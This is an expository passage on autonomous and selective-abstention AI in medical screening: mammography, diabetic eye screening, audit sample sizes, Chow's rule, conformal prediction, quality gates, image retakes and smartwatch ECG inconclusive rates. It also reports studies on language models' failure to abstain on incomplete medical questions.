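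In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested a one-sided design called decision referral on past mammograms. The software reported the mammograms it was confident were normal and passed the rest to radiologists without showing its predictions. A warning appeared if a radiologist cleared a mammogram on which the software was confident of a lesion. According to Jia and colleagues, sensitivity improved by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working alone. The warning explains how sensitivity could rise, since reporting normal mammograms automatically cannot find additional cancers.

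Vara, a company in Berlin, announced on September 2, 2026 that it had a CE mark for software that reports, without a radiologist, mammograms it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such clearance. The mark covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, so a much larger share of examinations could qualify than in a hospital's chest X-ray department.

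The evidence for this use is less direct than one might assume from the certificate. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study, PRAIM, tested a different mode of the software. PRAIM therefore did not measure what happens when no radiologist reads the cleared cases. *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Vara has also built a system to monitor the software in use.

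### Diabetic eye screening in England

England's diabetic eye screening programme has up to three human graders look at each patient's photographs. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), tested whether software could do the first check and leave humans only the patients it flagged. They ran eight commercial systems on stored photographs from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grades. If the software could not assess an image or failed for technical reasons, the visit counted as flagged for clinician review.

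The table shows three of the eight systems. The numbers of misses are approximate, because they are calculated from rounded rates.

| | MONA | EyeArt | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits removed from human grading | 77% | 52% | 27% |
| Sensitivity for disease that needs referral | 84.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Missed visits with disease that needs referral | 3,870 | 440 | 320 |
| Missed visits with proliferative disease | 63 | 12 | 10 |
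| Misses per 1,000 closed visits | 25 | 4 | 6 |

MONA removed the most work but missed about nine times as many visits as EyeArt. Most of those missed visits were by patients with mild retinopathy and signs of disease in the macula, the centre of the retina. All the systems rarely missed proliferative disease, the most advanced stage, with sensitivities from 95.8% to 99.5%. Human graders also miss some of these cases. Over eight years in two London programmes, first-level graders failed to refer 3.6% of active proliferative cases.

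Rudnicka and colleagues also tried adding some clinical context, as Jia and colleagues recommend, by sending every patient with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software's result. The lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%, while the lowest share of visits needing human grading rose from 23% to 35%.

A simulation from Seoul shows the loss of sensitivity more directly, because the same specialists read every photograph. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 6,904 photographs, all gradable, and software from VUNO, a company that had a co-author on the study. When the software's negative results stood without specialist review, specialists had about 92% fewer photographs to read for diabetic retinopathy. Sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, and specificity hardly changed.

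The study's tables imply that all three specialists found referable retinopathy in 417 photographs, and that the software cleared 15 of them, or 3.6%. VUNO's threshold was meant to miss only 1%. When the software also had to rule out two other retinal diseases, specialists still had to read 28% to 30% of the photographs. The software did not look for glaucoma, and specialists cannot notice it in photographs they no longer see.

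At the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain, the software issues no result alone. General practitioners see its proposal before they open the images, then decide whether to refer the patient. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* that the practitioners agreed with at least 94.6% of the proposals not to refer, but with between 23.4% and 86.6% of the proposals to refer. If the software had done the first check alone, people would have read less than a quarter as many cases, and the software would have missed no sight-threatening case that a general practitioner had referred. This comparison cannot reveal disease that both the software and the practitioner missed.

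The share of cases removed also overstates the time saved in all these studies, because clinicians read clearly normal images fastest and the cases left to them take longer on average. Nash and colleagues add that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become worse at recognising one, and that trainees need normal cases to learn from.

### Auditing the cases that nobody read

The main objection to letting normal results stand without human review is that if the system confidently calls an abnormal case normal, nobody sees the mistake. The usual reply is that people can check a random sample of the closed cases. In the English eye-screening model that researchers evaluated, graders would review a random 10% of the patients whom the software cleared, according to Retinal Physician. Nash and colleagues propose a similar audit for chest X-rays, which would also give radiologists some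 normal images to read.

The size of the sample depends on how rare the misses are. If the software is wrong in a share p of the cases it closes, the chance that a random sample of n closed cases contains no miss is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, this must be at most 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate among closed cases | Cases to check for a 95% chance of finding a miss |
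|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An audit for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases, assuming the auditor recognises every miss by the software. If the auditor recognises only four in five, the number rises to about 3,740. It could be higher still, because disease that the software overlooks may also be hard for a person to see.

One miss does not show that the miss rate is too high. To distinguish a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate twice as high, an audit needs about 9,000 cases. The clinic would then expect 9 misses at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one. If it raised the alarm at 15 or more misses, it would have a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting the higher rate.

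A national programme could do this easily. Retinal Physician estimates that the system that removed the most work in the London study would close about 1.7 million cases a year across England, so a 10% audit would cover 170,000. But if the hypothetical office described earlier screened its 1,000 people in a year and cleared 780, it would need almost four years to collect 2,995 closed cases, even if a clinician checked every one. Small clinics would have to pool their audits, perhaps through the manufacturer.

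Even a large audit does little for most of the patients whom the software wrongly clears. Suppose a programme closes 30,000 cases, misses disease in 30 of them and audits 10%. The auditors can expect to find about three of the 30. The programme can recall those three patients and correct the threshold for later ones, but the other 27 remain undiagnosed unless it reads the remaining cases. Auditing therefore guards well against a faulty system running unnoticed for years, but only partly meets the objection that nobody sees a particular patient's error.

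The programme also has to decide which misses count towards its limit. In the London study, even EyeArt missed disease needing referral in about 4 of every 1,000 visits it closed, so all eight systems would fail a limit of 1 in 1,000. EyeArt missed proliferative disease in only about 1 of every 9,000 visits it closed, and an audit would need to cover some 26,000 visits to detect a rate that low. Auditors should also compare the estimated number of misses with the number of diseased patients the programme found. In the Indian chest X-ray data, the software's miss rate was 1 in 1,000, yet it overlooked a third of the disease.

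## Setting the point at which the system withholds an answer

A design that lets only confident results stand needs one rule for what counts as confident and another for which images are good enough to analyse. A case that meets both rules gets a result; otherwise, the system abstains. How strict the rules are largely determines the abstention rate and limits the autonomous decision rate, which can never be higher than coverage.

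### The quality gate and the confidence gate

A quality gate checks the input before the software makes a diagnosis. In eye screening, it rejects pictures that are too dark, too blurred or badly framed. A confidence gate checks the diagnostic score afterwards and withholds the result if the score is too uncertain. IDx-DR has a quality gate but no confidence gate.

Either gate can pass a case that the other would stop. A sharp picture of a retina with very early disease passes the quality gate, even if its score is close to the threshold. A blurred picture can pass the confidence gate, because blur hides small lesions and the software may then give a score well below the threshold.

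A patient outside the system's intended use can pass both gates, because the image may be sharp and the confidence score high. Maximin Lange, who tested language models on medical cases with colleagues, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would make a fluent recommendation for a patient unlike any in its training data, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

### Chow's rule

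The standard way to set a confidence gate is to compare penalties. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case if rejection has a known penalty.

For a test with two possible results, let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let M be the cost of a missed disease, F the cost of a needless referral and R the cost of a clinician's review. The system has three options:

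- Report "not detected", with an expected cost of p × M.
- Report "detected", with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.
- Withhold the result and send the case for review, at a cost of R.

Withholding is cheapest when R is below both of the other costs, which gives:

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

Suppose that, on a common scale, a missed disease counts as a loss of 100, a needless referral as 5 and a review as 2. The system should then withhold an answer when the probability of disease is between 0.02 and 0.60. The table shows the expected losses for four patients.

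| Probability of disease | "Not detected" | "Detected" | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | "Not detected" |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Review |
| 30% | 30 | 3.50 | 2 | Review |
| 70% | 70 | 1.50 | 2 | "Detected" |

The system withholds an answer when the probability of disease falls within a band centred well below 50%, because missing a disease is 20 times as harmful as making a needless referral. If it withheld only results near 50%, it would clear patients with a 30% chance of disease.

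If a review costs 4 instead of 2, the band shrinks to between 4% and 20%, and the patient at 30% goes straight to a specialist. The two limits meet when R equals M × F / (M + F), which is about 4.76 here. Above that, review is never the cheapest option, so the system should answer every case, using a single threshold of F / (M + F), or about 4.8%.

The best setting therefore depends on the clinic as well as the software. A clinic with a reader on site should withhold more results than a remote clinic that pays for each review, so it should have a lower autonomous decision rate with the same product. This supports the claim that autonomy is a property of the workflow, although it doesn't show that clinics actually choose their settings this way.

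If the system refers patients by default when it withholds a result, withholding has the same effect as reporting "detected", so a confidence gate only lowers the threshold for referral.

The rule depends on the values chosen for R, M and F. R has to include the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes, and nobody can measure M and F precisely. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), which tests whether language models escalate the right patients, weights a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a needless escalation. The company calls this ratio provisional and bases it on the error rates that triage services tolerate, not on measured harm. If a missed disease were weighted at 35 instead of 100 in the example, the lower limit would rise from 2% to 5.7%. A clinic should therefore try several ratios between these values before it fixes a threshold.

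### Risk-coverage curves

A clinic that cannot agree on how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one can still examine how the threshold affects both. It ranks past cases with known diagnoses by the software's confidence, then calculates the error rate if the software answered only the cases above a given threshold. This error rate is the selective risk, and the share of cases answered is the coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

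Doku reports the points of such a curve for software that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, using accuracy instead of error:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step, so the confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. But the software reaches 98.6% accuracy only by leaving more than 99% of cases to people.

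Raising the threshold does not always improve accuracy. It removes the cases just above the old threshold, and accuracy on the remaining cases improves only if the software was less accurate on the removed ones. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the scores contain no "inversion zone", a range of confidence in which the software is right more often than it is above that range. As Doku admits, this is close to saying that higher confidence must go with higher accuracy. Designers can easily test for this by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next.

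Doku also distinguishes two sources of uncertainty to explain why the condition fails. Structural uncertainty comes from too little data, as with a rare diagnosis, while contextual uncertainty comes from something the software cannot observe, such as a change over time. The evidence comes from a model that predicts film ratings, with the number of past ratings used as the measure of confidence. For new users, withholding the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the model learned from old ratings and predicted later ones, withholding a tenth of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, higher than when none were withheld.

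A count of past ratings measures how much the model has seen, not whether people's tastes have changed since. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better signal. Using it reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small increase along the way. In a clinic, the equivalent change could be a new camera or a new group of patients, but Doku did not test this failure on patients.

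An ordinary risk-coverage curve also counts all errors alike, which is a problem in screening. Where disease is rare, the error rate can be low even when the system misses many cases, as happened in the Indian chest X-ray data. Designers should therefore draw a separate curve for the "not detected" results, or weight errors by how serious they are.

### Guarantees about future patients

A risk-coverage curve describes past cases. Three methods try to promise something about the next ones, and each needs a different assumption.

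| Method | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) | Every answer the system gives is right | Some rule the system can learn is always right, and the training labels contain no errors |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) | The error rate among answered cases is below a chosen limit, with high probability | New patients come from the same population as the test cases |
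| Conformal prediction | A set of possible diagnoses includes the true one for at least, say, 90% of patients | New patients and calibration patients are interchangeable |

El-Yaniv and Wiener's method considers every rule that fits the training data perfectly and abstains whenever two of them give different answers for a new case. If the true rule is among them, every answer the system gives is correct, though it may answer very few cases. This assumption is unrealistic for most medical images because specialists often disagree about the correct label. The IDx-DR trial, for example, had to settle its reference standard by majority vote.

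Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained neural network and a target error rate. Their procedure tries different thresholds on labelled cases the network has not seen, and chooses one at which even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate meets the target. As in an audit, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the clinic needs 299 answered cases without an error, or 473 with one. The procedure needs somewhat more, because trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target by luck.

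Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses instead of one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use it to measure the uncertainty of language models, with a 90% target. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, take the probability the software gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1.
2. Find the value that 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
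3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose own number does not exceed that value.

If the value is 0.80, the set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease, the set contains only "no disease", so the system can report that answer. For a patient with a 50% chance, the set contains both "disease" and "no disease", so the system withholds an answer.

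The 90% applies to all patients together, not specifically to those who get a single answer. If 500 of 1,000 patients get both diagnoses, their sets are always right. The 100 permitted errors could then all fall among the other 500, an error rate of 20%. And if only 5% of patients have the disease, a system that reports "no disease" for everyone meets the target while missing every case. A designer can avoid this by calibrating on diseased patients separately, so that the set includes the disease for at least 90% of them. Doku also mentions conformal risk control, a newer variant that can limit the rate of missed disease directly.

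### Poor calibration and changing patients

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so predictions made with about 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) explains that overconfident software lets errors through the gate, and underconfident software sends people cases it could have handled alone.

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. In the cost example, if patients with a reported risk of 1% really have a risk of 4%, the system clears them at an expected cost of 4 each, although a review would cost only 2. A risk-coverage curve only needs the score to rank cases correctly.

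A well-calibrated gate can become inaccurate when the patient population changes. Suppose a designer calibrates the software where 10% of patients have the disease, and a clinic uses it where 25% do. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds of disease at any given score are three times as high in the clinic. A reported probability of 2% then corresponds to an actual probability of about 5.8%, so the system clears many patients whom it should send for review. To keep withholding answers for actual probabilities between 2% and 60%, the clinic would have to withhold them for reported probabilities between about 0.7% and 33%.

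The same change violates the assumption behind Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee and conformal prediction that the old cases represent the new patients. Newer conformal methods can often restore the guarantee by recalibrating as patients change. Doku argues that moving the threshold is not enough if the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty, as the count of film ratings did.

Calibration can also vary within one hospital. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that how reliably language models estimate their uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and question type, so using a single threshold for every department would be risky.

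This point is especially hard to set for language models because they write a diagnosis as text and calculate the probability of each next piece of text, not of the diagnosis. Tang and Chen trained a medical model to give a probability to each option on a list. Compared with a text-generating model built on the same base, this cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten with similar accuracy, except at counting cells, where the text-generating model did better. The test sets had at most 200 cases per task, and the new model also had more detailed training labels, which may explain part of the improvement.

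### A quality gate that rejected almost nothing

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested eye-screening software in public clinics in northern India. They first ran three commercial systems on the same pictures of 500 eyes. Human graders called 3.2% of the eyes ungradable. One system rejected 6.2%, and the other two rejected none.

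Returning a result for every eye did not mean a system was accurate. One of the two systems that rejected nothing reported retinopathy in 89% of the eyes, while the graders found it in 27% of those they could grade. The researchers chose the other, which had the best overall accuracy, and its maker then trained it further.

Between February and June 2022, an optometrist used this system on 343 patients at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab. The results for image quality were:

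| | Graders: gradable | Graders: ungradable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: gradable | 636 | 46 | 682 |
| Software: ungradable | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 636 | 50 | 686 |

The software accepted 99.4% of the eyes (the paper gives 99.5%) but rejected only 4 of the 50 that the graders rejected. With only 50 such eyes, the true share it would reject could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, which is still very low.

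Of those 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, and the software accepted all 21. A cataract can hide retinopathy from the camera, and it may need treatment itself. A "no result" followed by a referral would have sent these patients to someone who could find both conditions.

The graders' judgment is an imperfect standard. They required at least 80% of the image to be visible and the smaller blood vessels to be clear, but software might find disease in a picture that a person cannot read. Showing this would require examining the same eyes in another way, because the graders could not supply a diagnosis for pictures they had rejected.

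Part of the high coverage came from better images. Duggal and colleagues report that poor lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. The team improved the equipment and set up darkrooms, where patients sat for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%. The health centre had both good images and a lax threshold for withholding an answer, and the software's abstention rate of 0.6% does not show how much each contributed to the coverage.

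### Language models that answer anyway

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually have no separate quality gate, so the model itself has to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Machcha and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions from medical exams, removing the most important fact from each question and adding an option to abstain.

Human annotators labelled a sample of 49 of these questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38. The models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained on 5 of those 38, or 13%, and on 2 of the other 11. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 27%. In the wider test, which included OpenAI's models, adding the option to abstain generally increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing the key fact did. This suggests that the models responded more to the format of the question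 than to the missing evidence.

Later models have the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from nearly 500 exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong answer 53% to 82% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and Claude Opus 4.7 worst, with GPT-5.4 in between. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the question was hidden.

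In realistic conversations where a patient left out important details but nothing sounded urgent, the five models in the study by Handler and colleagues gave premature advice in 73% to 96% of cases, compared with 5% to 36% when the case sounded urgent. Other language models scored these conversations, so the figures are less certain than those for the exam questions.

Instructing the models to abstain when uncertain reduced their average rate of wrong answers on the altered exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered questions, but Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost more.

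A test that contains only unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that always abstains. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using clinical scores, where a missing fact only sometimes changes the result. CHADS2, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts two points, while heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count one each. Two or more points mean high risk, so a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk whatever else is unknown. If a 60-year-old has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no previous stroke, the answer depends on whether she has diabetes.

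In general, a case is undecidable if its lowest possible score is below the threshold and its highest possible score reaches it. Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models 188 cases, leaving out any scoring system that a model could not explain correctly. The table shows how often two of the models were right when information was missing.

| | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable cases, plain prompt | 9% | 64% |
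| Undecidable cases, cautious prompt | 30% | 75% |
| Decidable cases, plain prompt | 90% | 83% |
| Decidable cases, cautious prompt | 83% | 74% |

The cautious prompt made both models better at withholding an answer when they should, but worse at answering when they could. In the step-by-step reasoning the researchers examined, three-quarters of the errors came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact.

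More recent models also differ in when they withhold a diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 on the same 200 descriptions, built from 50 synthetic patients. Each model could diagnose, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two models made different choices for 137 of the descriptions. Even with all the available evidence, Qwen requested more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Nobody had established the right choice for each case, so the study cannot show which model was best, but it does show that changing the model could greatly change how much work reaches clinicians.

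Cortico Health Technologies tested the newest models on escalation, which is a different skill from withholding a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each missed about 2% of serious cases and needlessly escalated about 27% of benign ones. The patients were synthetic, the rules for determining the correct answers were checked mainly by AI reviewers, and the company sells clinical software.

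### Telling a good camera from a weak gate

A low abstention rate can mean that the clinic takes excellent pictures or that the gate accepts poor ones. Four checks can help determine which.

| Check | Good camera | Weak gate |
|---|---|---|
| Graders judge the quality of the same images without seeing the software's output | They reject about as few as the software | They reject many that the software accepted |
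| Staff run deliberately blurred or darkened copies through the software | It rejects most of them | It accepts most of them |
| The clinic compares periods with good and bad lighting | Abstentions rise when the lighting is bad | Abstentions hardly change |
| Another system analyses the same images | It also rejects few | It may reject many more |

The first check is the most direct, and it exposed the problem in Moga. The last one works because both systems analyse identical pictures, so the camera cannot cause a difference between their results. For example, the extra abstentions by the 2022 version of IDx-DR must have come from the software, because both versions used the same people's data.

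For the second check, the clinic has to test the original images as well as the spoiled copies. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* shows why in a 2026 experiment on software that works out the order of events from clinical notes. One gate gave an answer for 148 of 150 intact notes and abstained on 297 of 300 copies with the evidence removed or hidden. Another version abstained on 96% of the intact notes, so a test with only spoiled notes could have made it look safe. Artificial blur may be easier to detect than a real cataract, so this check cannot replace the graders.

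A confidence gate needs a similar test, because a high abstention rate doesn't prove that the gate withholds the answers likely to be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade medical answers. The designer should record the answer the software would have given in each withheld case and compare it with the final diagnosis. If the withheld answers are wrong no more often than the released ones, the gate is no better than withholding cases at random.

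Yang and Wu tested how Qwen's choices changed when it could ask for a fact as well as diagnose or abstain. With the extra option, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made without it (44%), but also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones (41%). Because these rates are nearly the same, the option reduced the model's autonomy without making it much more selective.

These checks are informative only if the sample contains enough poor images. In Moga, the graders examined 686 eyes to find 50 that they would reject. At the 3.2% rejection rate in the earlier test, they would have needed about 1,560. A clinic with a very good camera therefore needs a larger sample to test its gate, or it can add poor images from elsewhere.

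## Acquiring the input again

When a picture fails the quality gate, the simplest response is to take another. This is the only fallback path that can still end with a result from the system. If the new picture passes, the patient counts towards the autonomous decision rate. The rate doesn't reflect the work of the assistant who takes the extra pictures, because the assistant doesn't judge the case. A clinic can therefore raise its rate by having staff spend more time retaking pictures.

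### Feedback, retries and a stopping point

Retaking a picture is easiest while the patient is still in front of the camera. In remote screening, specialists may find a picture too poor to grade days or weeks after the visit, and staff then have to call the patient back. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, describe a protocol that avoids this with AEYE-DS, software made by AEYE Health. The software checks each picture immediately, and the operator can retake a poor one. As in the IDx-DR trial, the protocol allows three attempts, then three more after eye drops. If those fail too, the software gives no result.

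Other protocols change the method sooner. In the main trial of Eyenuk's EyeArt, patients received eye drops after just one failed set of pictures, according to Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

Some software sets no limit on retakes. Medios, which works with a smartphone camera, prompts the operator to retake a poor picture until it passes. However, it can grade any picture and has no "no result" output. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) ran it without the prompts on pictures of 587 patients in Dominica. A human grader could not read either eye in 52 of these patients. The study's tables imply that Medios reported no referable disease in 20 of those 52. A clinic with such software has to set its own limit on retakes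 and refer the patients who reach it.

Changing the method can help more than repeating it. In the IDx-DR trial, the first attempt after eye drops produced more new results than the two undilated retries before it. A different camera can also help. In *Two Handheld Retinograph Devices Evaluated by Ophthalmologists and an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, staff photographed 2,130 patients with three cameras. Even after eye drops, ophthalmologists could not assess 28% of the pictures from one handheld camera and 8% from the other, compared with 0.9% from the Triton, a desktop device. A clinic that screens with a handheld camera could send patients whose pictures are unusable to be photographed with a desktop one, if there is one nearby.

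The operator's skill matters too. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a medical student who was learning to use the camera at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR could not analyse 47% of the student's examinations on the first day, but it analysed all those on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the failure rate had risen to 19%. The study covered only one student and 86 patients, but it suggests that before adding more retries, a clinic should retrain staff who rarely use the camera.

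### How much eye drops add

The Mayo Clinic in the United States screened 1,052 adults with IDx-DR over 18 months. Seminara's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* summarizes the results, which Mehra and colleagues published in 2022. The software gave a result for 580 patients (55.1%) without eye drops. Of the other 472 patients, 440 had eye drops and new pictures, and 385 of them then got a result, which raised coverage to 91.7%. Of the 87 patients who never got a result, 32 had not had the drops.

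If a clinic followed these results without anyone reading the images, eye drops would raise its autonomous decision rate from 55% to 92%. The Mayo Clinic's rate was zero because people also read every image.

A family practice in Columbus, Ohio, run by the hospital group OhioHealth, started screening with IDx-DR in September 2022 without eye drops. By May 2023, 36% of its examinations had given no result. *Dilation Before Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Performed in the Primary Care Setting* (Yun, Schell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the practice then offered drops to patients over 64 and to those with an earlier failed examination. Over the next eight months, the share without a result fell to 22% (82 of 371).

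The practice also found retinopathy more often, in 18% of examinations, up from 11%. Better pictures may explain part of this rise, but so may a change in who came for screening. The practice had no comparison group, so the effect of the drops is less certain than at the Mayo Clinic, where the same patients had pictures taken before and after the drops.

The EyeArt trial started with a higher share of gradable eyes. According to *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), the software graded 87.4% of eyes without dilating drops and 97.4% after staff dilated the eyes that had failed. Trained ophthalmic photographers took the pictures, and an ordinary office could not expect to have such staff. The trial also reported rates per eye, and the rate per patient could be lower because either eye can fail.

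All three sets of results are from before 2025. Two publications from 2026 report high coverage with little use of drops, but their patients attended between 2020 and 2023:

| | Result without eye drops | Result with drops if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, IDx-DR | 55% | 92% |
| OhioHealth, IDx-DR | 64% | 78% (drops offered to some) |
| EyeArt trial (eyes) | 87% | 97% |
| AEYE-DS trial, desktop camera | 88% | 99% |
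| Thunder Bay clinic, EyeArt | at least 92% | 94% |

The Thunder Bay figures come from a Canadian clinic that screened 202 patients with an average age of 71. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that only three needed drops and that the clinic referred the 13 whose examinations it could not complete. The study did not test whether the software's results were right.

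AEYE-DS needs one picture of each eye, while IDx-DR and EyeArt need two. This alone should reduce failures. If each picture had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 10% of patients would have at least one failed picture if two were taken, and 19% if four were taken. But fewer pictures show less of the retina. Even with two pictures of each eye, the software in the EyeArt trial missed one patient's bleeding because it lay outside the area they showed. In the AEYE-DS study, which company staff co-wrote, the reported sensitivity was 92% to 93%, so high coverage did not come with poor accuracy in those patients.

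Results from routine use in India are less encouraging. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied ARDA, Google software that has screened more than 600,000 people. Staff took up to three pictures of each eye and used drops if all three failed. In a random sample of 4,537 pictures, ARDA still rejected 20.9%, and ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The sample may include pictures that staff later replaced, so the share of patients without a result could be lower. Brant and colleagues explain that the designers set a strict quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that a clinic could loosen it.

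### The cost of eye drops and the choice of patients

Patients have to wait for dilating drops to work, and their vision is then blurred for some hours. The drops can also trigger acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, in people with a narrow drainage angle. This is rare; Hunfeld and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which it happened to 2 of 6,760 people. The AEYE-DS trials excluded people with a history of the condition, and an office that gives drops needs to ask about it.

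The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) questioned whether primary care offices would be comfortable dilating patients as the Mayo Clinic did. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues claim that only eye care providers can give dilating drops, which would remove much of the benefit of screening in primary care. The OhioHealth practice is a counterexample to that claim, although rules and insurance may differ elsewhere.

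Stopping early also has a drawback, because a retry can happen during the same visit, while a referral depends on the patient making another one. In a Liberian programme, staff referred people to an eye clinic when repeated attempts failed or when they saw something that needed a closer look. Only 218 of the 739 people referred went, according to *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*.

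A clinic can save time by giving dilating drops at the start to the patients most likely to need them. Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) call this predictive dilation in *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence*. They studied 241 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine, about half of whom got no result without drops. The odds of getting no result roughly doubled with every ten years of age and were also higher for smokers and people with type 1 diabetes.

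Their model used these and three other facts to predict who would fail. Given one patient who would fail and one who would not, it would rank the one who would fail as riskier 76% of the time. A clinic using such a model would still give drops to some people who did not need them and miss others who did, so it would still have to dilate patients after a failure. Shou and colleagues designed this workflow from past records and did not test it in use.

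Age alone is a useful guide to who needs drops. At the Mayo Clinic, coverage without drops was 62% for patients under 70 and 31% for older patients. With drops, it rose to 94% and 85%, respectively. Older patients gained more from the drops but were still more likely to end up without a result.

### Heart recordings marked inconclusive

Some smartwatches can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, while the wearer touches the watch with a finger of the other hand. The software then looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. If it can't classify the trace, the wearer can record another.

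Two studies each compared several devices on a single group of people. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* tested four devices on 206 patients, and *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* tested three watches on 200. The Apple figure for the second study comes from Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*.

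| Recordings without a classification | 206 patients | 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 9.5% |
| Samsung | 17% | 10% |
| Fitbit | 16% | not tested |
| AliveCor | 17% | not tested |
| Withings | not tested | 18.5% |

These figures vary about as much between studies as between brands, so they do not support a firm ranking of the brands. In the study of 206 patients, a new algorithm left only 10 of the 824 recordings unclassified, so many of the "inconclusive" labels depended on the manufacturer's software and its threshold rather than on unreadable traces.

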